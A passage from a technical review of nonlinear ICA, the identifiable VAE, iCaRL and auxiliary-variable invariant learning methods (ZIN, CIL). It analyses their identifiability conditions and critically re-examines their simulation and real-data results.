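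They also describe the normal distribution with changing mean and variance as too simple for the general theorem. This seems to be a slip, because their condition requires that the two statistics' vectors of first and second derivatives not be proportional, and the vectors here, $(1, 0)$ for $s_i$ and $(2s_i, 2)$ for $s_i^2$, are not proportional.

In one simulation, they mixed five latents with a random three-layer network, placed 65,536 data points on a two-dimensional grid, and used the grid position itself as $u$. In another, they used 10 to 300 time segments. The new method performed about as well as time-contrastive learning in both. Its theory does not require dividing a continuous index into bins, but they found that segments made the computation much easier.

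### The identifiable variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of a decoder, which turns latents into data, and an encoder, which estimates the latents from data. The latents usually have a fixed prior, such as independent standard normals. Rotating standard normal latents leaves their distribution unchanged, and the decoder can undo the rotation, so a model with mixed-up latents fits the data as well as the true one. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove that a similar ambiguity exists for every prior that does not depend on another observed variable.

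Their identifiable VAE, or iVAE, makes the prior depend on $u$ through the exponential family formula above. The data are $x = f(s) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent noise and $f$ gives different outputs for different latents. There may be fewer latents than observed variables. Training maximizes a lower bound on the log-probability of the data:

$$\log p(x \mid u) \geq \mathbb{E}_{q(s \mid x, u)}\big[\log p(x \mid s) + \log p(s \mid u) - \log q(s \mid x, u)\big].$$

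Here $q$ is the encoder's estimate of the latents. The first term in the brackets rewards accurate reconstruction, while the other two keep the estimate close to the prior for that value of $u$.

The theorem requires $nk + 1$ values of $u$ whose weight differences, $\lambda(u_l) - \lambda(u_0)$, form an invertible matrix. The next table lists the requirements for ten latents.

| Method and assumption | Values of u | For ten latents | Remaining ambiguity |
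|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive classifier, assumption of variability | 2n + 1 | 21 | Order, and an invertible function of each latent |
| iVAE, normal latents, only variances change (k = 1) | n + 1 | 11 | Order, and a function of each latent |
| iVAE, normal latents, means and variances change (k = 2) | 2n + 1 | 21 | Order, and a function of each latent |
| iVAE, normal latents, only means change (k = 1) | n + 1 | 11 | A linear mixture of all the latents |

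The last row matters for metadata because a change of scanner or season might do little more than shift the average of each feature. Suppose the latents are independent normals with variance 1, and $u$ changes only their means, $\mu(u)$. Rotating the latents by a matrix $R$ gives independent normals with variance 1 and means $R\mu(u)$. The rotated model fits the data equally well, so no number of scanners or months can separate the latents.

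Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on five simulated latents whose distributions changed across 40 segments of 1,000 points. They matched each recovered latent to a true one and averaged the correlations. iVAE's average was above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two variants designed to separate latents failed to recover the true latents.

They also built a case in which the mean of one observed variable differed enough between segments to identify them. Time-contrastive learning classified the segments accurately without unmixing the observed variables, so it failed to recover the latents. iVAE succeeded because it has to model all the data, not just recognize the segment. A network trained to identify the hospital could fail in the same way by relying on the hospital's logo.

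The guarantee for iVAE assumes infinite data, an encoder able to represent the true distribution of the latents, and training that reaches the best possible value of the bound. The published paper also claimed that the guarantee holds for discrete data. Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim, although their experiments suggest that recovery is possible with discrete data.

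### iCaRL: from recovered latents to invariant prediction

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) adds steps for selecting the latents that are safe to use, because recovering the latents does not identify which ones are. IRM's original guarantee covers only linear representations and classifiers, and the paper's method, iCaRL (invariant causal representation learning), is meant to remove that restriction.

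They assume that the environment and the label affect the image only through the latents, and that the label, given its direct causes, is independent of the environment. Their auxiliary variable is the label and environment together, $u = (Y, E)$.

This choice can violate iVAE's assumption that the latents are independent given $u$. If two latents cause the label, the label is a collider, so conditioning on it makes them dependent. Lu and colleagues therefore use a prior $p(s \mid Y, E)$ whose sufficient statistics include the output of a neural network that takes all the latents as input. This leaves the prior's normalizing constant unknown, so they fit the prior by score matching, which compares gradients of log-densities that do not depend on the constant.

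Once the model has recovered the latents, iCaRL tests them in pairs to find the causes of the label. Conditioning on the label should make two causes more dependent on each other. iCaRL then trains an ordinary classifier on the causes it has found.

The encoder needs the label as an input, so it can't be used in a new environment. iCaRL instead starts from latent values seen in training and searches for the latents from which the decoder best reproduces the new image. It then passes the latents that cause the label to the classifier. A further term is meant to keep the latents at a reasonable scale, but the printed formula adds it to a quantity being maximized. That would reward large values, so the sign is probably a misprint.

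The pairwise test has a more serious weakness, at least as the main text describes it. Suppose that a diagnosis depends on the size and the density of a shadow, and that technicians zoom in less on larger shadows:

zoom ← size → diagnosis ← density.

Zoom and density are independent, but they too become dependent given the diagnosis, so the test would classify zoom as a cause of the diagnosis. Lu and colleagues explicitly allow non-causal latents that share a cause with the label, so their assumptions do not exclude this case.

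The theorem also requires many combinations of label and environment. Each latent has at least two sufficient statistics, so ten latents require at least 21 combinations, and the neural network in the prior increases that number. A binary label would therefore require at least 11 environments. A continuous label can take many more values, and Lu and colleagues note that it may then be possible to recover the latents without the environment.

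### What iCaRL achieved

The next table compares iCaRL with ERM and IRM. Colored Fashion MNIST replaces the digits with clothing and shoes, and VLCS combines photographs from four collections.

| Task and measure | ERM | IRM | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST: test accuracy | 10.5% | 62.8% | 68.8% |
| Colored Fashion MNIST: test accuracy | 22.5% | 55.3% | 73.6% |
| VLCS: test accuracy | 77.4% | 78.1% | 81.8% |
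| Regression, latents observed directly: squared error | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Regression, linear mixing: squared error | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Regression, nonlinear mixing: squared error | 220.79 | 149.60 | 28.16 |

iCaRL scored within three points of ERM trained on images without the colour shortcut, which reached 71.4% on the digits and 74.7% on the clothing. On VLCS, iCaRL beat the best of nine other methods by 3.1 points. Lu and colleagues also generated new images by changing single latents in the model trained on digits. Changing a latent that the test had marked as a cause altered the digit's shape but not its colour, while changing a non-causal latent altered only the colour.

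However, the theorem does not cover the digit experiment. With ten latents, it requires 21 combinations of label and environment, but two labels and two training environments give only four. The accuracy is evidence that the method can work outside its theory, but it does not confirm the theory.

In the regression, the target $Y$ equals one latent, and the other latent is $Y$ plus noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 or 2 in training and 100 at test time. Lu and colleagues describe iCaRL as comparable with ERM and IRM in the first two versions, but its errors were about 1, while those of the other methods were 0.00. Since $Y$ has variance 1, always predicting its average would also give an error of 1. Under nonlinear mixing, iCaRL's error of 28.16 was the lowest of the methods tested but far worse than always predicting the average.

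Another simulation, with two causes of the label and four environments of 1,000 examples each, supports the more flexible prior. iCaRL's model recovered both latents up to their order and a function of each, but an ordinary VAE, iVAE and a related method with a partly restricted prior did not.

### Opposite demands on the same variable

A variable can suit ICA but not invariant learning, or the reverse, because the two have different requirements. ICA needs $u$ to change the distribution of every latent, except in special cases. In the exponential family theorem, a latent that $u$ leaves unchanged contributes a row of zeros to the matrix of differences, which must be invertible. Invariant learning needs the label to be independent of $Z$ given the invariant features, and only the label's relationship with the spurious features has to change with $Z$.

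The environment in Colored MNIST is a good $Z$ but a poor $u$, because each shape and each colour is equally common in both environments. Shape and colour are also dependent within each environment, because both are related to the label. Adding the label to $u$, as iCaRL does, removes that dependence and makes the distributions of both features vary with $u$. The theorems concern continuous latents, while these features are binary, so the example is only an illustration.

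Conversely, Hyvärinen and colleagues list the class label as a possible $u$, since it can affect the distributions of many latents, but it violates the preserving condition when used as $Z$.

Norman and Meir (2025), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective*, reverse ICA's requirement. Using environment labels but no class labels, they look for features with the same distribution in every environment, which are the latents that ICA could not identify. Their linear method, for two environments, finds directions in which the data vary equally in both and keeps those with the most variation. This criterion ignores class labels, so it shares CORAL's weakness when prevalence differs between environments.

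*Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) gives each latent its own auxiliary variable and requires that no other latent or auxiliary variable improve the prediction of that latent. A single hospital name or timestamp shared by all the latents does not fit this setup.

Full recovery may also be more than prediction requires. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, study a target $Y$ caused by latents that the researcher sees only through an unknown mixing $g$. They suppose that experiments can set every latent to any value, and seek the predictor with the lowest worst-case error. The best predictor is $f \circ g^{-1}$, which first unmixes the data and then applies the causal relation $f$. But for any invertible function $\Psi$,

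$$f \circ g^{-1} = (f \circ \Psi^{-1}) \circ (\Psi \circ g^{-1}).$$

The right side describes a model with scrambled latents and a classifier that undoes the scrambling. This model makes the same predictions as the original, so invariance alone cannot identify the latents, even with unlimited experiments. Requiring $f$ to be linear is not enough. For example, if $Y$ depends on only one of two latents, the other can still be distorted arbitrarily.

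Bing and colleagues point out that leaving the invariant features mixed together does no harm if the aim is robust prediction, where only the combined function matters. An invariant learning method only has to keep the spurious features out of its representation. ICA requires $2n + 1$ values of the auxiliary variable because it separates the individual features, which the classifier does not need.

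### How much data recovery takes

The original theorems assume unlimited data. Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, gave the first finite-sample bound for the contrastive method. Their measure of failure is the set of mixed derivatives $\frac{\partial^2 v_i}{\partial h_j \partial h_k}$ from the earlier proof, which are zero when the latents are fully separated. Leaving out some constants, the bound on their expected squared size is of the order

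$$\frac{1}{\sigma_*^2}\left(\mathfrak{R}_N + \nu + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\right)^{1/2},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $\delta$ the permitted probability that the bound fails. The term $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures the complexity of the network and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The term $\nu$ is the loss that remains because the network cannot represent the ideal score exactly, and $\alpha$ is a limit on the size of the score. Finally, $\sigma_*$ is small when the difference vectors in the assumption of variability are nearly dependent.

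If $\nu$ is zero, the bound shrinks as $N^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples. The bound is larger when variability is weaker. If $\sigma_*$ halves, the bound grows fourfold, and compensating takes 256 times as many examples. This is an upper bound, so the method may do better in practice, but the bound assumes that training finds the best solution and that the learned mapping is invertible.

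A larger network lowers $\nu$ but raises $\mathfrak{R}_N$. Lyu and Fu looked for this trade-off in simulations with two latents and five time segments, the minimum under the $2n + 1$ condition. With 5,000 or 10,000 examples, recovery improved as the hidden layers grew from 4 to 64 units and declined beyond that. They also extracted five features from 14-channel recordings of brain activity, using 60 time segments of 200 examples each, and predicted from the features whether the person's eyes were open. Prediction errors also rose when the network was widened beyond 128 units.

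A more recent preprint claims a much simpler rule. According to Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, the number of examples needed to bring the average correlation with the true latents to $1 - \epsilon$ is proportional to

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2 \Delta},$$

where $d$ is the number of latents and $\Delta$ is the smallest divergence between the latents' distributions at any two values of $u$.

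The formula cannot hold under the paper's stated assumptions, because $\Delta > 0$ is a much weaker condition than the assumption of variability. Suppose there are three independent latents, and $u$ takes two values and changes only the first latent. If the other two are standard normal, $\Delta$ is positive, but rotating those two leaves the data's distribution unchanged, so no number of examples can separate them.

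Jiang reports that simulations closely matched the predicted effects of $d$ and $\Delta$, but not the predicted gain in precision from more data. The error should fall in proportion to $n^{-0.5}$, where $n$ is now the number of examples. Among the 15 configurations tested, the first in which the error fell had an exponent of −0.0014, so a hundred times as much data would lower the error by about 0.6%. Jiang attributes the discrepancy to the limits of neural network training, not to the theory.

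## Simulations in which the spurious feature is known

In a simulation, researchers choose how each feature relates to the label, so they know which features are spurious. They can then check whether a model trained with an auxiliary variable stops relying on the spurious feature when the variable meets ZIN's two conditions, and still relies on it when the variable breaks one. With real data, nobody can be sure which features are invariant, so a good test score has several possible explanations.

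### A correlation that changes over time

The main simulation by Lin and colleagues has one invariant feature, one spurious feature and a time index between 0 and 1. The label is the sign of the invariant feature, but the simulation reverses it in 10% or 20% of cases, so a model that uses only the invariant feature can be right at most 90% or 80% of the time. The spurious feature is a noisy signal of the label. It points to the label in 99.9% of examples in the first half of the period, and in 70%, 80% or 90% of examples in the second half, depending on the setting.

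ZIN received the time of each example as $Z$, while IRM received the true division into halves. Lin and colleagues tested the models on four data sets in which the spurious feature predicted the label correctly at different rates, from almost always to almost never. The table gives the lowest of the four accuracies. The last two columns come from *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, which repeated the simulation ten times.

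| Spurious feature right, second half | Limit for the invariant feature | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | IRM | ZIN, repeat | IRM, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 57.31% | 16.80% | 85.36% | 85.47% | 85.86% | 86.20% |
| 70% | 80% | 25.81% | 49.15% | 75.39% | 75.65% | 76.60% | 76.58% |
| 80% | 90% | 41.97% | 46.67% | 82.91% | 83.25% | 84.86% | 84.42% |
| 80% | 80% | 15.07% | 56.35% | 72.77% | 73.39% | 75.12% | 74.80% |
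| 90% | 90% | 23.39% | 53.81% | 75.89% | 76.48% | 78.62% | 77.89% |
| 90% | 80% | 7.57% | 59.36% | 64.69% | 65.33% | 67.45% | 68.72% |

ZIN stayed within 0.7 points of IRM in every setting, so here the time index worked almost as well as the true partition. In the repeat, ZIN was slightly ahead in four of the six settings, but each difference was smaller than one standard deviation. However, the design suits ZIN because there are only two features, the correlation changes in a single jump, and ZIN's default number of environments equals the true number.

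Both methods do worse as the two halves become more alike. When the rate in the second half rises from 70% to 90%, ZIN loses about ten points. This fits the theory, in which a smaller difference between environments requires a much larger penalty weight.

One can calculate how much each model still depends on the spurious feature from the averages over the four test sets, which Lin and colleagues also report. A fixed model's accuracy changes linearly with the rate at which that feature is right. If that rate rose from 0 to 100%, ZIN's accuracy would rise by about 4 points in the easiest setting and 18 in the hardest, and ERM's by 36 and 91. This assumes that the lowest rate in the test sets is 0.1%, as in the repeat. Lin and colleagues print 10%, but that would put ERM's accuracy above 100% on one of the other test sets, so it is probably a misprint.

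Across the six settings, EIIL does better the worse ERM does, without exception. This is because EIIL looks for the split of the data that most violates invariance for its first-stage model, as *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* describes. If that model relies only on the spurious feature, the split separates the examples where the feature predicts the label correctly from those where it doesn't. The invariant feature is equally reliable in both groups, so the split is close to ideal. If the model also uses the invariant feature, as it does in the easiest setting, the split makes that feature look unstable too.

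HRM (heterogeneous risk minimization), which also infers environments without metadata, scored about 50% in every setting, no better than guessing. In the repeat, its worst accuracy ranged from 8% to 60% and was always within 1.5 points of ERM's, so the original scores probably reflect a failure in training rather than a property of the method. Group DRO received the true halves in the repeat but reached only 54.9% in the easiest setting and 36.4% in the hardest, so the right partition is not enough without a suitable objective.

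### Location instead of time

In the two-dimensional version, each example has coordinates $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the spurious feature's reliability depends on which quarter of a square the example comes from. ZIN received the coordinates, and IRM received the true quarter for each example. The table again gives the worst accuracy.

| Spurious feature right, by block | Limit for the invariant feature | ERM | ZIN | IRM |
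|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9%, 99.9%, 70%, 70% | 90% | 59.48% | 87.23% | 82.24% |
| 99.9%, 99.9%, 70%, 70% | 80% | 27.25% | 78.04% | 71.25% |
| 99.9%, 90%, 80%, 70% | 90% | 59.35% | 86.29% | 83.79% |
| 99.9%, 90%, 80%, 70% | 80% | 27.25% | 77.49% | 73.33% |
| 99.9%, 99.9%, 80%, 80% | 90% | 44.65% | 85.75% | 81.48% |
| 99.9%, 99.9%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 16.60% | 77.25% | 69.97% |

ZIN beat IRM in all six settings. This is odd because IRM was given the true blocks, which are a function of the coordinates, while ZIN had to infer environments from those coordinates. Lin and colleagues suggest that duplicated environments are the cause. In four of the settings, the blocks form two identical pairs, and their plot of the inferred environments for one of these settings shows that ZIN merged each pair. But ZIN also led by 2.5 and 4.2 points in the two settings where all four blocks differed, so duplication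 can be only part of the reason.

In the first setting, IRM scored 83.71% on average and 82.24% at worst, while ZIN scored 88.66% and 87.23%. The gap between average and worst is nearly the same for both methods, so IRM had removed the spurious feature about as well as ZIN. IRM's lower accuracy on both measures suggests that it made poorer use of the invariant feature. Noise could cause this, because splitting the data into four environments instead of two halves the number of examples in each, and chance differences between environments add to the penalty on every feature. Running IRM with the duplicated blocks merged would test this explanation.

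Noise of that kind would not explain a similar result in the simulation with time, which has only two true environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* tests a penalty based on the size of the gradient instead of its square. The version with only the time index beat the version with the true partition in five of the six settings, by up to 5.7 points.

IRM with true environment labels is not a guaranteed upper limit on performance. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a nonlinear predictor whose IRM penalty on the true environments is tiny. This predictor matches the best invariant predictor on almost all of the training data and the ERM solution on all other inputs. If the test data lie far enough from the training data, it behaves almost entirely like ERM.

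### Five choices of Z

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) objects that ZIN's requirements for an auxiliary variable are "unverifiable without more assumptions". A simulation avoids this problem because its designers know how every variable was generated. Lin and colleagues used the last setting in the table above, where the spurious feature is right 99.9% of the time in one half of the square and 80% in the other. They state that its reliability changes only along $r_2$, and their results agree, although the order in which they list the blocks implies $r_1$. They then trained ZIN with five different inputs to the partition function.

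| Z | Preserving condition | Distinguishing condition | Average accuracy | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | Holds | Holds | 78.80% | 77.25% |
| $r_2$ only | Holds | Holds | 78.79% | 77.21% |
| $r_1$ only | Holds | Fails | 56.30% | 16.84% |
| Features $X$ | Fails | Holds | 59.85% | 25.99% |
| Features and label, $(X, Y)$ | Fails | Holds | 71.09% | 58.85% |

The two choices that meet both conditions come within three percentage points of the 80% limit, and adding the irrelevant coordinate does no harm. With $r_1$ alone, the worst accuracy is 16.84%, almost the same as ERM's 16.60%. The theory predicts this for an uninformative variable.

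With $X$ as the auxiliary variable, the partition depends on the spurious feature, which carries label information that the invariant feature lacks. A partition computed from $X$ adds no information to a model that already uses all of $X$, so ZIN's objective favours keeping both features. The result is again close to ERM.

The accuracy in the last row is much higher than the theory predicts. When $Z$ includes the label, the ideal objective reduces to ordinary training, which should give a worst accuracy near 17%. The measured value was 58.85%, close to EIIL's 58.72% in this setting. This is probably because the practical algorithm, like EIIL, fits the partition to a model from the first stage and then fixes it. The resulting split partly separates examples where the spurious feature is right from those where it is wrong, which is useful even though $(X, Y)$ violates the preserving condition.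 The conditions therefore correctly predict which choices of $Z$ succeed, but not how badly the others do.

Both rows that break the preserving condition use the training features or the label itself. Neither uses metadata that cause the label, result from it or share a hidden cause with it, although metadata are more likely to fail in these ways in practice. The simulations also keep the two labels equally common at every time and place, so they never produce a prevalence shift like the one between the two hospitals in the earlier example. The results are good evidence that $Z$ must expose the spurious feature, but they provide little evidence about metadata that are related to the label.

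Lin and colleagues also varied the number of inferred environments in this setting and found that it had little effect, especially from four upwards.

### Colored digits with the roles reversed

The comparison between Colored MNIST and its reversed version, in which colour is the invariant feature, tests the impossibility result but does not include ZIN. In the table, "LfF" stands for learning from failure, a method that focuses on the examples a simpler model gets wrong. The oracle is an ordinary model trained on the invariant feature alone.

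| Method | Environment labels | Shape invariant | Color invariant | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% | 94.6 |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% | 95.4 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% | 85.0 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% | 151.1 |
| Oracle | Not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% | 157.1 |

A method without environment labels should learn the same rule from both versions, which limits the sum of its accuracies on the two test sets. The paper does not report these sums. A rule based on shape is right 75% of the time on the first test set and 10% on the second, for a sum of 85. A rule based on colour is right 10% and 85% of the time, for a sum of 95. The three methods without environment labels all have sums close to 85 or 95. Only IRM, which had the labels, clearly exceeds this range.

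The same ambiguity arises with graphs. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* gives two sets of environments that produce identical training data when mixed, so any algorithm must fail on one of them. In its experiments, two methods that infer environments from the graphs did worse than ERM.

### One jump and 1,024 environments

When Lin, Zhou and colleagues divided Colored MNIST into 1,024 environments, IRMv1 and REx fell to about 50%, while CIL reached 67.2%. CIL's result is close to the 66.4% that Lin and colleagues obtained for IRM with the two original environments, although in a different experiment. CIL thus seems to recover most of the performance that the other methods lost under the finer division.

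A single jump halfway along the index also suits CIL, because it shifts the mean times that CIL's penalty compares.

### Gradual drift

Lin, Zhou and colleagues then let colour's reliability change gradually over 1,000 time points, either linearly or as a sine wave. Shape matched the label 75% of the time throughout. The table shows each method's best result, which for IRMv1, REx and Group DRO is the best across several numbers of bins. Diversify is designed for time series.

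| Method | Training, line | Test, line | Training, sine | Test, sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 13.5% | 87.3% | 16.1% |
| Group DRO | 99.2% | 30.3% | 99.2% | 30.2% |
| IRMv1 | 51.0% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 50.0% |
| REx | 82.1% | 49.3% | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| Diversify | 50.0% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 50.3% |
| CIL | 57.4% | 57.2% | 69.8% | 59.5% |

CIL has the highest test accuracy in both cases, but guessing would give 50% because the two classes are equally common. On the straight line, CIL classified only 57.4% of its training images correctly, compared with the 75% that shape alone allows, so it had lost much of the invariant feature along with the spurious one.

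CIL leads the next-best method by 7.1 points on the line and 4.5 on the sine wave, slightly less than the 8% and 5% that Lin, Zhou and colleagues state. Its results varied widely over the five runs, with standard deviations of 6.9 and 8.7 points. The lead on the sine wave is only slightly larger than the standard error of CIL's average, about 3.9 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

The baselines are also weak. IRMv1 failed here even with two bins, but IRM scores well above 60% on the original Colored MNIST, which has two environments. An unsuitable penalty weight may explain the failure. Group DRO must have memorized training labels, because it reached 99.2% training accuracy even though the experimenters had flipped a quarter of the labels at random. REx learned something, since it classified about 82% of the training images correctly, but it still relied partly on colour.

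CIL did better in the earlier simulation with 2,000 examples. That simulation has two invariant dimensions and 20 spurious ones, and the invariant signal is right 90% of the time. It draws the label first and generates the invariant features from it, so these features are effects of the label, like the radiological finding in the hospital example. They remain invariant only because the two labels are equally common at all times.

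CIL compares only mean times, so its penalty cannot detect drift that is symmetric about the middle of the period. Simulating such drift would show how much accuracy CIL loses as a result.

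## Real data sets with metadata chosen by the authors

Lin and colleagues tested ZIN on house prices, photographs of faces and satellite records of land cover. Lin, Zhou and colleagues tested CIL on the same house-price data, on insurance claims and on the load on computer servers. In each case, the researchers who proposed the method also chose the auxiliary variable and the split between training and test data.

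### House prices by year of construction

The house prices come from Kaggle. Models train on houses built from 1900 to 1950 and predict prices for those built from 1951 to 2000, with the year of construction as $Z$. Lin and colleagues normalize prices among houses built in the same year, so the model predicts how expensive a house is for its age. No true partition exists, so they use five decades as the environments for IRM and Group DRO.

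| Method | Training error | Test error | Error in the worst test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.114 | 0.476 | 0.670 |
| IRM, by decade | 0.133 | 0.446 | 0.682 |
| Group DRO, by decade | 0.121 | 0.689 | 1.005 |
| HRM | 0.347 | 0.462 | 0.572 |
| EIIL | 0.684 | 0.963 | 1.391 |
| ZIN | 0.228 | 0.334 | 0.482 |

ZIN's mean squared error on the test data is 30% lower than ERM's, but its training error is twice as high. ERM's test error is four times its training error, and some of that gap may be ordinary overfitting. If so, any penalty that kept the model from fitting the training data so closely might have helped, even if it didn't use the year. Running ZIN with shuffled years would test this. In the shuffling experiment described earlier, *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* reports that two related methods did worse without the real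 values.

The year probably does not meet the preserving condition, because building materials, layouts and regulations all changed over the century and can affect the price directly. Normalization removes the year's effect on the average price, but not its effect on how much each feature is worth. A second bathroom might add more to the price of a house from 1910 than to one from 1950, because fewer of the older houses have one. ZIN would then penalize a feature that buyers pay for.

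Lin and colleagues also list the year among the 17 predictors. If the model received the year as an input, ZIN's ideal objective would not remove anything, because a representation that contains $Z$ has no gap, as in the hospital logo example. No one has identified a spurious feature in these data either, so the lower error is not direct evidence that ZIN removed one.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues turned the task into classifying whether a house is more expensive than the average for its year. CIL classified 79.29% of the test houses correctly and ERM 73.94%. ERM's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.04 points, so CIL's lead over ERM is a little over two standard errors. CIL beat the best competitor, IRMv1 with 50 bins (75.40%), by 3.9 points, so the paper's reported improvement of "over 5%" holds only in relative terms.

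### Smiling faces and other annotations

CelebA is a collection of annotated celebrity photographs. The task is to recognize whether the person is smiling. Lin and colleagues arranged the data so that most women smile and most men do not, which makes gender a known spurious cue. They withheld gender from ZIN and gave it one, four or all seven of these annotations: young, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, big nose, bags under eyes and chubby.

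| Method | Training accuracy | Mean test accuracy | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.97% | 70.76% | 47.58% |
| ZIN, one annotation | 90.62% | 70.79% | 47.62% |
| ZIN, four annotations | 83.57% | 75.20% | 63.47% |
| ZIN, seven annotations | 83.06% | 76.29% | 67.27% |
| Group DRO, given gender | 89.32% | 74.28% | 58.11% |
| IRM, given gender | 81.30% | 78.44% | 75.03% |

Using one annotation made no difference to worst-case accuracy, while using seven closed about 72% of the gap between ERM and IRM. Lin and colleagues say this supports their advice to use as much metadata as possible. But they do not say which annotations the smaller sets contain, so the choice of annotations may matter more than the number.

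An annotation can reveal gender as unstable only if it carries information about smiling among people of the same gender. Wearing glasses probably carries little. High cheekbones carry more, but this annotation is probably an effect of the label. If the sets follow the order of the list, "high cheekbones" first appears in the set of four, where accuracy jumps. Repeating the experiment without it would show how much of the gain it accounts for.

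Another doubt is that the experimenters may have linked gender to smiling by selecting photographs according to both. Any annotation related to gender would then also be related to selection, which is a version of the invalid selection diagram. The harm may be small in practice, because the mouth in the photograph nearly determines the label and an annotation can therefore add little information.

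The evidence for the distinguishing condition is better, because each person's gender is known and the condition can be checked directly. Lin and colleagues found that smiling matched gender at different rates in ZIN's two inferred environments.

IRM's 75.03% may not be an upper limit. Two papers that repeat the experiment, *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* and *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025), use gender itself as IRM's environment label. In theory, IRM then does not penalize a model that relies on gender, for the same reason that it does not penalize the model that relies on the hospital's logo. IRMv1 may succeed anyway because it checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help.

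### Land cover by location or climate

In the land-cover task, the input is a series of satellite measurements, with eight values at each of 46 points in time. The label is one of six types of land cover, such as grassland. Models train on places outside Africa, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses places in Africa. Lin and colleagues tried either latitude and longitude or the time averages of six climate variables as $Z$.

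| Method | Africa (OOD) | New places outside Africa |
|---|---|---|
| ZIN, location | 66.06% | 72.18% |
| EIIL | 64.79% | 72.61% |
| ZIN, climate | 62.50% | 72.56% |
| LfF | 61.69% | 66.24% |
| ERM | 58.31% | 75.92% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the gap between location and climate to the information climate provides about land cover. The data do not establish this, because location nearly determines average climate and the paper does not compare how informative each variable is about the label.

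Neither variable looks valid under the theory. Land cover causes the satellite signal, and the mix of land types varies by region, so the preserving condition fails for the useful features, as it did for the radiological finding at the two hospitals. Location still raised accuracy in Africa by almost eight points, which suggests that the violation did limited harm or that the gain has another source.

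The 3.6-point gap has other possible explanations. Coordinates tend to produce compact regions, while climate groups distant places with similar weather, so the two partitions may expose different spurious features. The climate network also has six inputs instead of two, which may make it harder to train. The gap could also be due to chance, since Lin and colleagues give no spread for these results.

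### Insurance fraud by age

The insurance data, also from Kaggle, contain 13 features of each claim, including demographic and policy details. The label is whether the claim was fraudulent, and the continuous index is the customer's age. Models are trained on customers aged roughly 19 to 49 and tested on those aged 50 to 64.

CIL reached 75.01% on the older customers, compared with 72.84% for ERM and 73.20% for REx. The main comparison uses the REx result with ten bins, but the paper's appendix reports 74.43% for REx with two bins. That reduces CIL's lead to 0.6 points, less than one standard error. IRMv1 also did better with two bins than the 67.28% in the main comparison.

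Age is a questionable choice of index. It may affect the risk of fraud through circumstances not covered by the 13 features, such as debts. It may also affect the label, because insurers record only the fraud they detect, and they may investigate younger customers more often. In either case, the useful features would fail the preserving condition and CIL would penalize them.

The accuracies are also hard to interpret because the paper does not report the share of claims that were fraudulent. If 75% of the claims were honest, a model that never flagged fraud would be as accurate as CIL.

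### Server load by minute of the day

The server data come from the cloud systems of the payment service Alipay. The task is to predict whether processor use exceeds 13%, using ten features such as network traffic and the number of containers (isolated units of running software). The index is the minute of the day, with 30 records for each of the 1,440 minutes. Lin, Zhou and colleagues chose 10:00 to 15:00 as the test period because the workload varied most and was unstable then.

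CIL reached 71.29%, compared with 66.49% for IRMv1 with one-hour bins and 57.38% for ERM. This is CIL's largest gain over ERM among the three tasks, but the test period was chosen for its instability.

The minute of the day is more likely to meet the condition than age or year of construction. Traffic causes processor load, so a busier hour can change how often the load crosses the threshold without changing the load that a given amount of traffic produces. The condition would still fail if scheduled jobs, such as nightly backups, used processor time that the ten features do not reflect.

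The test period lies near the middle of the index, with training data on both sides. If the features became less reliable toward midday and recovered symmetrically afterwards, CIL would miss the change because it compares mean times. Its good result suggests that the real pattern was less symmetric, or that CIL helped in some other way.

### Number of runs and choice of settings

Lin and colleagues do not state how many times they ran ZIN on the real data, and they report standard deviations only for CelebA. Lin, Zhou and colleagues report five runs for each of CIL's three tasks, but their appendix lists some of the same figures for competing methods as averages of three runs. The CIL row in that appendix table repeats results from the simulated data, so it cannot be used to check the main comparison.

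The results depend on how the researchers chose the weight of the invariance penalty, which often lowers accuracy under the training conditions. On land cover, for example, ZIN with location was 3.7 points less accurate than ERM outside Africa. Anyone who tuned the weight on data from the training environments would therefore tend to set it to zero. The alternatives are to hold out whole environments, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend for anchor regression, or to use the test data, which makes the results too optimistic. Neither the ZIN paper nor the CIL paper describes a validation set.

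Lin, Zhou and colleagues varied CIL's settings on the server data and reported accuracy on the test period. Weights from 1,000 to 1,000,000 all gave about 70%, and a weight of 100 gave 67.60%. The size of the networks that predict the time mattered more. With 32 hidden units, accuracy fell to 64.24%, below IRMv1's. A run that appears to use the same settings as the main comparison averaged 70.40% with a standard deviation of 1.18 points, whereas the main comparison gives an average of 71.29% and a standard deviation of 0.04 points.

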